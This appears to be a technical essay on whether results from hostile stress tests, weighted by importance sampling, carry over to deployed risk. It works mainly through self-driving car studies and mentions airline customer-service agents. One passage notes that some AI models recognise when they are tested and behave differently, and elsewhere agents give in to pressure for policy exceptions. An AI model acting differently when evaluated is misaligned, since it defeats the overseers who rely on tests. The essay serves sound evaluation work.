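# Does stress-testing agents in deliberately hostile environments give safety evidence that transfers to real use?

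## What a stress test measures and when its result carries over

Stress testing means evaluating a system under harsher conditions than it normally meets. For autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), evaluators often do this by making the other parties in the scenario difficult to deal with. For example, they fill a simulated road with drivers who cut in or refuse to brake, or simulate a customer who keeps demanding a refund that company policy forbids. They then count how many times the system fails.

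A developer or regulator usually wants to know the deployed risk, which is how often the system causes a given harm in real use, per mile, per conversation or per task. This risk depends on the base distribution, the range of situations the system meets in real use, with their real frequencies. A stress test instead measures the failure rate under a proposal distribution, an altered range of situations that the evaluator samples from and in which failures are more common. The difficulty is in using that rate to estimate the deployed risk.

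### Why evaluators do not simply wait

Running a system in ordinary conditions and counting its failures avoids the distortions of a test environment, but it works badly for rare harms because showing that they are rare takes many trials. If a system fails with probability $r$ in each of $n$ independent trials, it passes all of them with probability $(1-r)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $r$ gives roughly $3/n$, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ clean trials. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that never appear in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. If the search was careless, failures may have been missed, and the true rate could be well above $3/n$.

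Kalra and Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. American driving at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse, a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), so the requirement has barely changed. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over those 275 million miles and finish with none only about 22% of the time. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only bounding it, requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate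 would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Simulation makes each trial easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. In his lectures *Monte Carlo*, the statistician Art Owen (2018) calculates that estimating a one-in-a-billion probability with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 billion plain samples. He recommends taking more samples from the region where failures occur, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. Much stress testing skips the correction.

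### Possible, safer, or how often

Consider a self-driving car that meets another car at a junction where the other driver ought to give way. In real use the other driver fails to yield in 1 of 1,000 encounters. When that happens, the self-driving car crashes with probability 0.01. Otherwise it crashes with probability 0.00001. Its deployed risk is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 + 0.999 \times 0.00001 \approx 0.00002,$$

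or 2.0 crashes per 100,000 encounters. Almost exactly half of that comes from drivers who fail to yield, and half from ordinary encounters that go wrong for some other reason.

Now an evaluator builds a test in which half the drivers fail to yield. The car crashes about 500 times per 100,000 encounters, roughly 250 times the real-world rate. The evaluator then has to work out how those 500 crashes can be used.

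One genuine crash in a stress test is enough to show that the failure is possible, provided the situation could arise on a real road. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the equivalent point about software: an evaluator looking for agents that delete databases may need only a small number of confirmed incidents, and should focus on not missing any. In vehicle testing, searching for any crash at all is called falsification. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) criticizes falsification on the grounds that it loses the link to how likely each crash is, which developers need to know to decide what to fix first. That is a fair objection to using falsification to set priorities, but a crash found this way is still as good evidence as any other that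 a flaw exists.

Stress-test scores can also rank systems in the wrong order, because the test doesn't distort every system's score equally. Suppose a second car crashes less often than the first when another driver fails to yield (with probability 0.005), but slightly more often in ordinary encounters (0.00003). In the hostile test it crashes half as often as the first car, about 250 times per 100,000 encounters against 500. On the road its risk is higher, at 3.5 crashes per 100,000 encounters against 2.0. The ranking reverses because the two cars have different weaknesses and the test exaggerates only the first car's. Uncorrected scores rank two systems reliably only when one does at least as well as the other in *every* kind of situation, since then no change in the mix of situations can reverse the order.

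Kirgis and colleagues studied AI agents playing airline customer-service staff. Two older models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored about the same on completing tasks reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the simulated customer pressed for an exception to policy. Which model is safer to deploy depends on how many customers press for exceptions.

The most demanding claim is that the failure rate in use is some particular number. For that, the evaluator has to undo the distortion.

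### Weighting the results

The standard way to do it is importance sampling: draw situations from the proposal distribution, then reweight the results to estimate a rate under the base distribution. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of situation $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ for its probability in the test, and $F(x)$ for an indicator equal to 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The estimate from $n$ test situations is

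$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i).$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the importance weight. A failure in a situation that the test makes 500 times too common counts as one five-hundredth of a failure. The correction works because situation $x$ appears in a share $q(x)$ of the trials and each failure in it counts as $p(x)/q(x)$, so $q(x)$ cancels and the weighted failure rate equals the true rate on average.

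For the junction test the ingredients are these:

| Other driver | Share in real use | Share in the test | Weight | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to yield | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Yields | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.00001 |

In 100,000 test encounters, there would be on average 500 crashes with drivers who fail to yield and half a crash with drivers who yield. Each crash in the first group counts as 0.002 and each in the second as 1.998, so each group contributes about 1.0. The total is 2.0 per 100,000, which is correct.

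Whether a stress test's result carries over to real use depends on five conditions. Every way of failing that can occur in real use must also be possible in the test. The base distribution, which describes how often each situation occurs in real use, must be accurate. The system must act the same in a given situation whether that situation arises in the test or in real use. The simulator must accurately reproduce real conditions, and the measure of failure must correctly identify failures. Finally, the weights used to convert test results into an estimate for real use must not be too uneven for the number of trials.

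### Uneven weights

The weak spot in the table is the half a crash with a yielding driver, which is an average that no single test can produce. In about 61% of tests of this size, there are no such crashes, and the estimate comes out near 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.91 to 1.09. In another 30%, there is exactly one, and the estimate is 3.0. The estimates average 2.0 over many repetitions of the whole test, but evaluators generally run it once.

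This stress test estimates the crash rate no more precisely than plain sampling would. It produces 250 times as many crashes, but nearly all of them come from the half of the risk that was already easy to measure, and it samples the other half less often than ordinary traffic does. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that more hits on the rare event do not by themselves give a better estimate. A stress test is efficient for the share of the risk that lies in the condition it exaggerates. If the car had never crashed with yielding drivers, the same test would have cut the variance about 500-fold.

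A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For weights $w_i$ it is

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

One of Owen's examples estimates the chance that a ten-stage software project runs past 70 days. Quadrupling the average length of every stage gave 10,000 simulated projects an effective sample size of 4.9, with 43% of the weight on a single project. Stretching only the four stages that determine the finishing date, and running 200,000 simulations, raised the effective sample size to about 7,470. A stress test should likewise distort only the conditions that drive the failure.

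A high effective sample size is only weak evidence that an estimate is reliable, although a low one is a clear warning. For the junction test it is about 50,000 out of 100,000, which looks healthy because the formula uses the weights of all encounters, while the problem lies in the weights of the crashes. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper condition, based on the importance weight of a failure as it would occur in real use, divided by the true failure rate. As failures become rarer and the number of samples $n$ grows, the estimate converges to the true rate if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with $n$. At the junction the ratio is about 100 for crashes with drivers who fail to yield and about 100,000 for other crashes. As a rule of thumb, the test therefore needs well over 100,000 encounters.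 The condition is hard to apply because it depends on the true rate and the real failures, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

Long scenarios make the weights more uneven, because the weights for each step multiply. Suppose each trial is a drive through ten junctions, the driver encountered at each one fails to yield half the time, and the whole drive gets a single weight. Then 100,000 drives have an effective sample size of about 100, because nearly all the weight falls on the one drive in 1,024 where all ten drivers yield. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the necessary sample grows exponentially with the divergence between the target distribution and the proposal (for a rare event, the target is the distribution of real failures). They also warn against judging convergence by the variance observed in the sample, which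 the usual confidence interval is based on.

### Missing ways to fail

Suppose the evaluator lets no driver yield. Each crash now has weight 0.001, and the estimate is 1.0 per 100,000. This estimate omits half the risk because crashes with yielding drivers never appear in the test. With 100,000 encounters, the 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06, which excludes the true rate. More trials would only narrow the interval around the same wrong estimate.

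Owen's formal condition is that $q(x)$ must be above zero wherever a failure has some probability in real use. A proposal can meet this condition and still miss half the failures. Arief and colleagues prove this with a system that fails when a normally distributed quantity goes too far in either direction, tested with samples centred on one of the two failure regions. Suppose the limits are plus and minus 3 standard deviations and the test is centred on plus 3. The true failure rate is 0.27%, but a test sample lands beyond the opposite limit only about once in a billion draws. In any test of practical size, the estimate is therefore close to 0.135%, and the error computed from the data looks small. The estimator is still unbiased on average over infinitely many tests, because a sample beyond the opposite limit would carry an enormous weight, but a test of a million draws is very unlikely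 to include one.

Automated search for dangerous situations does not remove the problem, and can cause it. Cross-entropy, a popular adaptive method, repeatedly shifts the proposal towards the worst outcomes found so far. Owen shows it settling on one of two equally likely failure regions and underestimating the failure rate by about half. The natural fix is a mixture of proposals, one for each known way of failing, but this can still miss unknown ones. Another is to run a fraction of the trials under undistorted conditions. If one junction encounter in ten comes from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed 10 and every real failure is possible in the test. But a crash with a yielding driver then turns up only about once in a million encounters, so estimating its rate again takes a very large sample.

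Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. Their method learns a region that encloses all the failures and estimates the probability of landing in it. The guarantee assumes that any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is plausible for a car following too closely at ever higher speeds, but less obviously true of a system whose failures are scattered.

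### The wrong picture of the world

The weights depend on an assumed rate at which real drivers fail to yield, which the test cannot confirm. If the real rate is 1 in 200, the car's risk in deployment is 6.0 per 100,000, but the estimate is still 2.0. O'Kelly and colleagues write that their crash probability is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the base distribution. They learned theirs from public recordings of human drivers on a stretch of Californian highway, and they acknowledge that such recordings do not show how people behave around self-driving cars.

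In their simulation, 1.3 million plain samples gave a rate of 12.4 per million for a dangerous event, with a standard error of 3.1, and 100,000 weighted samples gave 19.8, with a standard error of 8.9. The two estimates agree within their wide margins of error. At three milder thresholds for danger, the weighted estimates were 12% to 19% below the plain ones, in one case by about two and a half standard errors. Chance could explain these gaps, and so could undersampling of some kind of failure. Both sets of estimates come from the same simulated traffic, so agreement between them shows that the weighting works, but not whether the simulated traffic resembles real highway traffic.

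Better data can correct this error after the test. Once someone observes that 1 driver in 200 fails to yield, the evaluator can recompute the weights for the old test results and get 6.0 without running new encounters. Reweighting cannot recover crashes that never appeared in the test, however. A false base distribution also doesn't undermine the claim that a failure is possible. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method still finds dangerous scenarios when the traffic model is inaccurate.

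### A system that reacts to the test

Suppose the car slows down when its software judges the surrounding traffic to be aggressive. In a test where half the drivers fail to yield, the car drives slowly throughout, which halves its crash probability with those drivers from 0.01 to 0.005 and lowers the weighted estimate to 1.5. On a real road, where one such driver arrives after hundreds who yield, the car has not slowed down and the risk is still 2.0. The weights correct for how often each situation occurs, but not for the car behaving differently in that situation during the test. AI models can react to a test more directly, since some of them recognise when they are in one.

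In principle, the evaluator can fix this by redefining the situation to include everything the system responds to. A driver failing to yield after a run of bad drivers would then count as a different situation, with a different weight, from a driver failing to yield after a run of good ones. But each trial would then be a whole drive, and the weights would multiply as they did with ten junctions.

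The remaining condition concerns the simulator and the definition of failure, where errors can be indistinguishable from errors elsewhere. If simulated brakes grip better than real ones and a quarter of the crashes vanish, the estimate is again 1.5. Problems with the definition are subtler. O'Kelly and colleagues scored danger by the time left before a collision, measured from the centre of the car. They found that the most extreme events included many sideswipes, because a car's centre is closer to the other vehicle when the car is hit from the side. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

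A confidence interval measures how much the estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the test with the same missing situations, assumed frequencies and cautious car, so it reveals none of these problems. From the test results alone, an evaluator who sees 1.5 cannot tell whether the car was cautious, the brakes were too good, or the risk really is 1.5. That takes evidence from outside the test, such as recordings of how the car behaves when a real driver fails to yield, or a count of crashes after deployment.

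## Exaggerated lane changes and braking in simulated traffic

In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2016) at the University of Michigan applied importance sampling, a statistical method long used in finance and telecommunications, to automated driving. They simulated a common hazard, a slower car cutting in ahead, but made the cut-ins more dangerous than real ones. They then weighted the results to estimate the crash rate in ordinary traffic. To their knowledge, nobody had generated safety tests for automated vehicles this way before. Other researchers have since extended the method to complete driving systems and applied the same mathematics to language models.

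### From recorded lane changes to dangerous ones

The base distribution came from a project that recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Ninety-eight of them had a camera system that measured the distance to other vehicles. The researchers found 403,581 lane changes in the recordings from these 98 vehicles and kept the roughly 174,000 in which the gap between the two cars was closing.

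They described each cut-in by three quantities at the moment the other car crosses the lane marking: that car's speed, the gap between the cars, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Small gaps and short times are dangerous, so they modelled the reciprocals, which puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail. They drew the speed directly from the recordings. They fitted a Pareto distribution, whose tail falls off slowly, to 1/gap, and an exponential distribution, whose mean depends on speed, to 1/time. The other car then holds a constant speed, so once the three values are drawn, the outcome depends on how the tested car responds.

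To make the cut-ins more dangerous, the researchers did not modify the speed but drew the other two quantities from exponential distributions with adjustable means. A larger mean makes severe cut-ins far more frequent, though mild ones still occur.

The difficulty is choosing how far to shift each mean. An ideal proposal distribution would contain only the cut-ins that end in a crash, in their real proportions. Every sample would then carry the same weight, equal to the crash rate, and a single simulation would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the crash rate. The cross-entropy method looks for the closest match to it among distributions of a simple type, starting from a rough guess. Let $x_j$ be the value of 1/gap in simulated cut-in $j$, $w_j$ its importance weight, and $F_j$ an indicator equal to 1 if the event of interest happened and 0 otherwise.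 The new mean is

$$m = \frac{\sum_j w_j F_j x_j}{\sum_j w_j F_j}.$$

The new mean is the average of 1/gap among the failures found so far, with each failure counted at its real-world frequency. The evaluator simulates again with this mean and repeats the process until the mean settles. Zhao and colleagues ran ten rounds of 100 cut-ins to find the skew for conflicts, in which the tested car comes within 30 feet of the other car's rear bumper. For crashes, which are rarer, they used rounds of 500.

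In the search for conflicts, the method shrank the gaps and left the time to collision almost unchanged. In the search for crashes, it shortened the time to collision and left the gaps almost unchanged, because the car's emergency braking responds to time to collision. A car that is near another but approaching it very slowly counts immediately as a conflict, yet it can easily avoid a crash. A test tuned to produce near misses may therefore be a poor test for crashes.

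The researchers then used importance weights, calculated from the gap and time of each simulated cut-in, to convert the conflicts and crashes into rates for ordinary traffic. To estimate injuries, they multiplied each crash's weight by the probability of a moderate-to-fatal injury, which rises with the closing speed at impact.

### What the speed-up counts

Zhao and colleagues ran skewed and unskewed simulations until each estimate had an 80% confidence interval of plus or minus 20%. Plain sampling needs about 41 events to get there. The skewed estimates converged to the plain ones, with these savings:

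| Event | Miles without skew | Miles with skew | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The paper bases its claim that the method is 2,000 to 20,000 times faster on these ratios, but much of the saving does not come from the skew. For conflicts, the skew cut the number of simulations from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the saving comes from counting, in the unskewed total, the 7.64 miles that a car drives on average between closing lane changes, which any simulation of lane changes would skip. For crashes, the skew accounts for a factor of roughly 150 if a simulated cut-in covers about a tenth of a mile.

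The tested vehicle was itself a simple model. It combined a cruise control that keeps two seconds behind the car ahead with an emergency brake approximated from track tests and manuals of a 2011 Volvo V60. The model was given the exact gap instead of estimating it from cameras. The researchers warn that their brake may not represent production systems well. The experiment is evidence that the weighting works, but the crash rate implied by the stopping rule, about one per 150,000 closing cut-ins, does not describe any real car.

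### Braking, one step at a time

A car ahead can brake at any moment, so a test of car-following needs a model that runs over time. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, built one from 163,332 episodes in the same Michigan recordings. In steps of 0.3 seconds, the lead car's acceleration $a$ depends on its previous acceleration and speed $v$:

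$$a_{k+1} = 0.034 + 0.852\,a_k - 0.0014\,v_k + u_k.$$

The last term is the driver's unpredictability, a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of about 0.39 metres per second squared.

Making the lead driver more erratic by drawing $u_k$ uniformly from a range six standard deviations wide did not give the researchers a reliable crash rate, even after a million simulations. Random jolts mostly cancel out, and the following car copes with them. A crash requires a particular sequence of jolts, so the researchers calculated the most probable sequence of $u_k$ that produces a crash at a given moment and shifted the mean at each step to match it. They did this for every feasible crash time and picked one at random for each simulation. In the resulting crashes, the lead car typically speeds up, the tested car accelerates to catch up, and the lead car then brakes hard while the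 tested car is going too fast. The researchers point out that the European crash-test programme, Euro NCAP, had no such manoeuvre in its protocols.

Estimating the crash rate took 3,840 simulations instead of 430 million, a reduction by a factor of 112,000. The factor was 135,000 for injuries and 328 for conflicts. Zhao and colleagues summarise the range as 300 to 100,000. These are ratios of simulations, so they are not comparable with the lane-change ratios, which are ratios of miles. They are large partly because the events are so rare. The stopping rule implies about one crash in 10 million episodes, so plain sampling wastes nearly all its runs on uneventful episodes.

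The researchers could also solve for the braking pattern that would defeat the tested vehicle, because it was again a simple controller whose equations they could write down and include in the calculation. The method would not have this advantage with a real car.

### Complete driving systems

O'Kelly and colleagues tested neural networks that drive from camera images or laser range data, on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of highway with five other cars. To model the other drivers, they trained pairs of networks in which one drives and the other tries to tell its driving from recorded human driving. They trained several of these driver models and used the variation among them to define a distribution of driving styles, treating 404 network parameters as random. Starting positions, angles and speeds brought the total to about 500 dimensions, compared with three for a cut-in.

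The cross-entropy method learned to generate traffic that boxed in the tested car, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling and, for the laser-based system, reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of 2 to 16.

In the car-following test, conflicts happened about once in 26,000 simulations, and the skew cut the number of simulations needed by a factor of 328. The rarest events that O'Kelly and colleagues measured happened about once in 80,000, which should have allowed a larger saving, so rarity does not explain why their gain was so much smaller.

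Part of the explanation is that a neural network has no equations the evaluator can solve, so the evaluator has to run it to learn what defeats it. Another part is that skewing quantities that don't affect crashes increases the number of simulations needed. Suppose 400 of the random quantities have no influence on crashes, and the evaluator shifts each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The shifts produce no extra crashes, but they make the weights uneven enough to multiply the number of simulations needed by $e^{4}$, or about 55. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed each network parameter's mean to move by at most 0.01, which also kept the simulated drivers plausibly human. Traffic this close to normal produces only modestly more accidents. A later approach disturbs traffic only at a few critical moments, which keeps most of the weights at 1.

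A more flexible search can recover some of the lost efficiency. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. They began with multilevel splitting, which runs a batch of random simulations, replaces the safest with slightly altered copies of the more dangerous ones, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If one simulation in ten passes each of four successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10. They then trained a neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as the proposal distribution, which increased the reduction to a factor of about 100.

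A simulation counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so the failures include some near misses. About 1 in 10,000 simulations failed. Each lasted up to ten seconds at around 20 metres per second, so 10,000 of them cover about 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles), which gives an estimate of one failure per 1,250 miles.

OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles on real highways by then. One failure per 1,250 miles would mean around 8,000 failures, but Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because on the road a human supervises OpenPilot and can take over, and most cars that use it have a radar, which the simulation left out. The conversion to miles also assumes that every stretch of highway has six cars packed into the same short scenario. The paper's only outside figures for comparison are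 manufacturers' reports of how often safety drivers took control, and manufacturers have no common definition of these takeovers.

The individual failures are better evidence than the rate. Many involved low sun or heavy rain. In one, glare blinded the camera, and the software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planning module didn't allow enough for that uncertainty, and the car accelerated into the one ahead. Testing vision and planning separately would have missed this flaw.

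### A small error bar around half the risk

When O'Kelly and colleagues tested the camera-based system, their weighted estimates were 33% to 56% below the plain ones at all four danger thresholds. Like the smaller gaps in their other test, these could be due to chance, or the proposal could have missed some of the ways the car fails.

An evaluator can overlook half the risk in this way even when the overlooked kind of crash occurs in the test. Suppose a car can crash because another car cuts in too sharply or because the car behind follows too closely. The severities of the two causes are independent and normally distributed, and the car crashes if either is more than 4 standard deviations above its average. Each cause has a probability of 3.2 per 100,000, so the true crash rate is 6.3 per 100,000.

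Now suppose the search has found only the cut-in crashes. The proposal raises the average severity of cut-ins from 0 to 4 but doesn't change the behavior of the car behind. About 5,000 of 10,000 simulations end in a crash. The weighted estimate is 3.2 per 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 3.3, but the true rate is more than 40 standard errors away.

In about 73% of such tests, the car behind never follows so closely that it can't avoid a crash. When a case does occur, it hardly changes the estimate, because the same simulation usually includes an exaggerated cut-in. Such cut-ins are very rare in real traffic, so the simulation gets a tiny weight, about 1/3,000 for a cut-in severity of 4. An evaluator could therefore see this kind of crash in testing and still report only half the actual risk.

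Splitting the same 10,000 simulations between exaggerated cut-ins and exaggerated tailgating gives an estimate of 6.3, with an interval of about 6.1 to 6.6.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, measured the effect in a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions. As in Owen's example, cross-entropy with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one region. Its estimate was about 50% too low, though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. It did well with a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions. Multilevel splitting, which Norden and colleagues used for their initial search, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The failures in that problem were far rarer than OpenPilot's, at one setting about 4 in $10^{24}$, so the result does not show that the OpenPilot estimate is wrong. Norden and colleagues also checked their estimate against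 160,000 plain simulations. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, those contain only about 16 failures, enough to reveal a large omission but not a modest one.

### Bounding the rate from above

Arief and colleagues' upper bound relies on the assumption that any encounter more extreme than one that ends in failure also ends in failure. It follows that if an encounter is safe, every encounter that is milder in all respects is safe too.

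If one simulation in the example has a severity of 3.9 for both the cut-in and the car behind, and ends without a crash, then everything below 3.9 on both scales must be safe. Counting all the rest as crashes gives an upper bound of 9.6 per 100,000, against a true rate of 6.3. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many ways the car can fail. But the bound is tight only if some safe simulations are close to the point where crashes begin. If the most severe safe run had been at 3.5 on both scales, the bound would be 47 per 100,000.

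With more variables, the edge of the region known to be safe becomes jagged, and each corner needs its own component in the proposal. Arief and colleagues smooth the edge with a neural network trained to separate crashes from safe runs, then make the network stricter until it labels nothing outside the proven region as safe. In a car-following test with 15 random accelerations, this cut the number of corners from 5,644 to 42. About 1,000 simulations, taking 400 seconds, were enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. They estimate that the same check would take 3.7 months with plain simulation.

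The guarantee also requires that the random quantities follow a known distribution with thin tails, such as the normal, and that the search find every corner that matters. The assumption about extremes is the hardest to accept for driving. In the car-following crashes that Zhao and colleagues generated, the lead car sped up before it braked. If it had braked hard from the start, the tested car would have slowed down too and might have been safer. Arief and colleagues say only that their own driving example comes close to meeting the assumption.

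An upper bound is also awkward for comparing two cars, since the one with the higher bound may have the lower risk. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) introduces Deep Importance Sampling, which trusts the neural network's picture of where the failures are and estimates the rate directly. Its driving test had one car cutting in front of the tested car while another followed behind:

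| Method | Simulations needed | Estimate relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 431,210 | 1.0 |
| Deep Importance Sampling | 178,832 | 1.01 |
| Upper bound | 32,044 | 5.33 |
| Upper bound, refined in rounds | 40,231 | 2.49 |

The direct estimate was accurate but saved only a factor of 2.4. On a harder problem, a classifier misreading noisy images of traffic signs, it saved a factor of 43, and over 600 when the errors were even rarer. However, the direct estimate lacks the protection against missed failures. In the traffic-sign test, the researchers stopped the search after 72 hours with 100 corners, knowing there were many more. If the network is wrong about where the failures are, the estimate can be too low without warning, as in the example with two causes.

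### Unbiased relative to the traffic model

Zhao et al. and Norden et al. both call their estimates unbiased, which means only that the estimates are correct on average for the simulated traffic. If real drivers brake harder or cut in more sharply than the model allows, the weighted estimate, the plain estimate and the upper bound all describe the simulated traffic rather than real traffic.

Estimates of rare failures are especially sensitive to errors in the traffic model, because they depend on the part of the model with the least data. In the lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues found that a Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted the inverse of time to collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential for simplicity. If the true distribution were a Pareto with the same mean and a slightly heavier tail (a shape parameter of 0.1), 35% of cut-ins would exceed the mean,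 close to the 37% under the exponential. But 57 per 100,000 would exceed ten times the mean, compared with 4.5 under the exponential. If crashes came from these extreme cut-ins, the exponential would underestimate the crash rate by a factor of about 12, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. A follow-up study, *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in the Frontal Cut-in Scenario* (2016), replaced the single curves with ones assembled from several pieces, which can follow the tail more closely where there are recordings to fit.

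Learned traffic models remove the need to choose a curve by hand, but they also have to extrapolate. O'Kelly and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which simulated drivers of the kind they trained resembled recorded drivers in speed, lane changes and hard braking. That supports the model for common behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about the combinations that occur once in 80,000 simulations, which is where the estimated risk comes from.

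Norden and colleagues acknowledge that no search method can correct for unrealistic models of human behaviour, and they call validating such models an open research question. Their estimate also depends on the weather they assumed. Low sun caused many of OpenPilot's failures, so if blinding glare is half as common on real highways as in their simulation, those failures should count for half as much.

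## Rare adversarial moves in otherwise ordinary traffic

When O'Kelly and colleagues adjusted hundreds of features of the surrounding drivers at once, they could shift each one only slightly before the importance weights became too uneven. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues at the University of Michigan instead left nearly all the traffic unaltered and made a single car do something dangerous at a moment when it could cause a crash. Their tested car drives continuously among many others, whereas Zhao and colleagues had simulated one cut-in or one braking car at a time.

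### How the simulator picks a move

The base distribution came from two Michigan recording projects, one of which Zhao and colleagues had also used. The researchers kept only highway driving in daylight on dry roads, which included about 14,000 lane changes. In the simulation, a background car has 33 possible moves. It can change lane to the left or right, or stay in its lane with one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 metres per second squared. Each car draws a move at random once per simulated second, with probabilities based on how often recorded drivers made each move at similar speeds and distances.

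To choose which moments to alter, the simulator has to predict which moves by nearby cars would endanger the tested car. The evaluator usually can't see inside that car's software, so the researchers used a stand-in built from two standard traffic-engineering formulas, one for following the car ahead and one for changing lanes. For each move a nearby car could make, the simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that the stand-in would then crash. The product, called criticality, is zero if human drivers never make the move or if the move would never cause the stand-in to crash.

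At most moments all the scores are zero and every car drives normally. Otherwise the simulator selects the car with the highest total score and draws its move $u$ from the proposal distribution

$$q(u) = \varepsilon\,p(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{p(u)\,c(u)}{\sum_{u'} p(u')\,c(u')}.$$

Here $p(u)$ is the move's probability in ordinary traffic, $c(u)$ is the stand-in's probability of crashing after it, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of draws that follow ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues recommend setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.5.

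Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in during this second, and no other move is dangerous. The second term of the formula then falls entirely on the cut-in:

| Move | Probability in ordinary traffic | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 0.0001 | 0.50005 | 0.0002 |
| Does anything else | 0.9999 | 0.49995 | 2.0 |

The weights multiply over a whole test, as they did for the drive through ten junctions, but unaltered moves have a weight of 1, so they don't change the product.

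### Why altering a few moves is affordable

Each test in the experiments covered 400 metres, during which the nearby cars made about 90 moves. The simulator altered one or two of these on average. With the numbers in the table, each altered move halves the effective sample size, so 100,000 tests with two altered moves have an effective sample size of about 25,000. Altering all 90 moves this way would halve it 90 times, and no feasible number of tests would be enough.

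Feng and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate has two parts. The first depends on how well the proposal distribution suits the altered moves, regardless of how many other cars are on the road. The second comes from leaving the rest of the traffic unaltered. If a crash also requires an unaltered car to do something unusual, the evaluator has to wait for that to happen by chance. This second part is small when one driver's move largely decides whether there is a crash. In support, the researchers cite US records for 2018, in which 91.5% of fatal injuries came from crashes involving only one or two vehicles.

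The theorem assumes that the altered moves are independent of everything else, but in traffic a cut-in makes the cars behind it brake. The weighted estimate is unbiased even without this assumption, but the theorem can't guarantee the method's efficiency on a simulated highway, and measuring that takes an experiment.

### Agreement with long ordinary simulation

The researchers tested two simulated cars. One used the same kind of formulas as the stand-in, and the other was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for good outcomes. They counted the tests needed to estimate each car's crash rate to within 30%:

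| Tested car | Miles per crash | Ordinary tests | Tests with altered moves | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| Neural network | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |

The speed-up was twelve times larger for the car that resembled the stand-in less. That car crashed a third as often, which slows ordinary testing, but this explains only a quarter of the difference.

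The speed-up for the neural network is also uncertain. When the researchers repeated its evaluation ten times at each of three settings of $\varepsilon$, it took between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, well below the 23,200 of the main run. One would expect this spread if a few heavily weighted crashes determine when the interval looks narrow enough. An evaluation that stops before any of those crashes occur will tend to underestimate the crash rate.

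Before weighting, the neural network crashed in about 1 test in 22, nearly 300,000 times its rate in ordinary simulation. After weighting, the total crash rate and the rates for each of five crash types matched those in ordinary simulation within the 30% margin. The match by type is more convincing because the total might have matched even if the search had missed a way of crashing, as the cross-entropy searches did in earlier examples. Comparing the rates by type would probably have revealed the gap.

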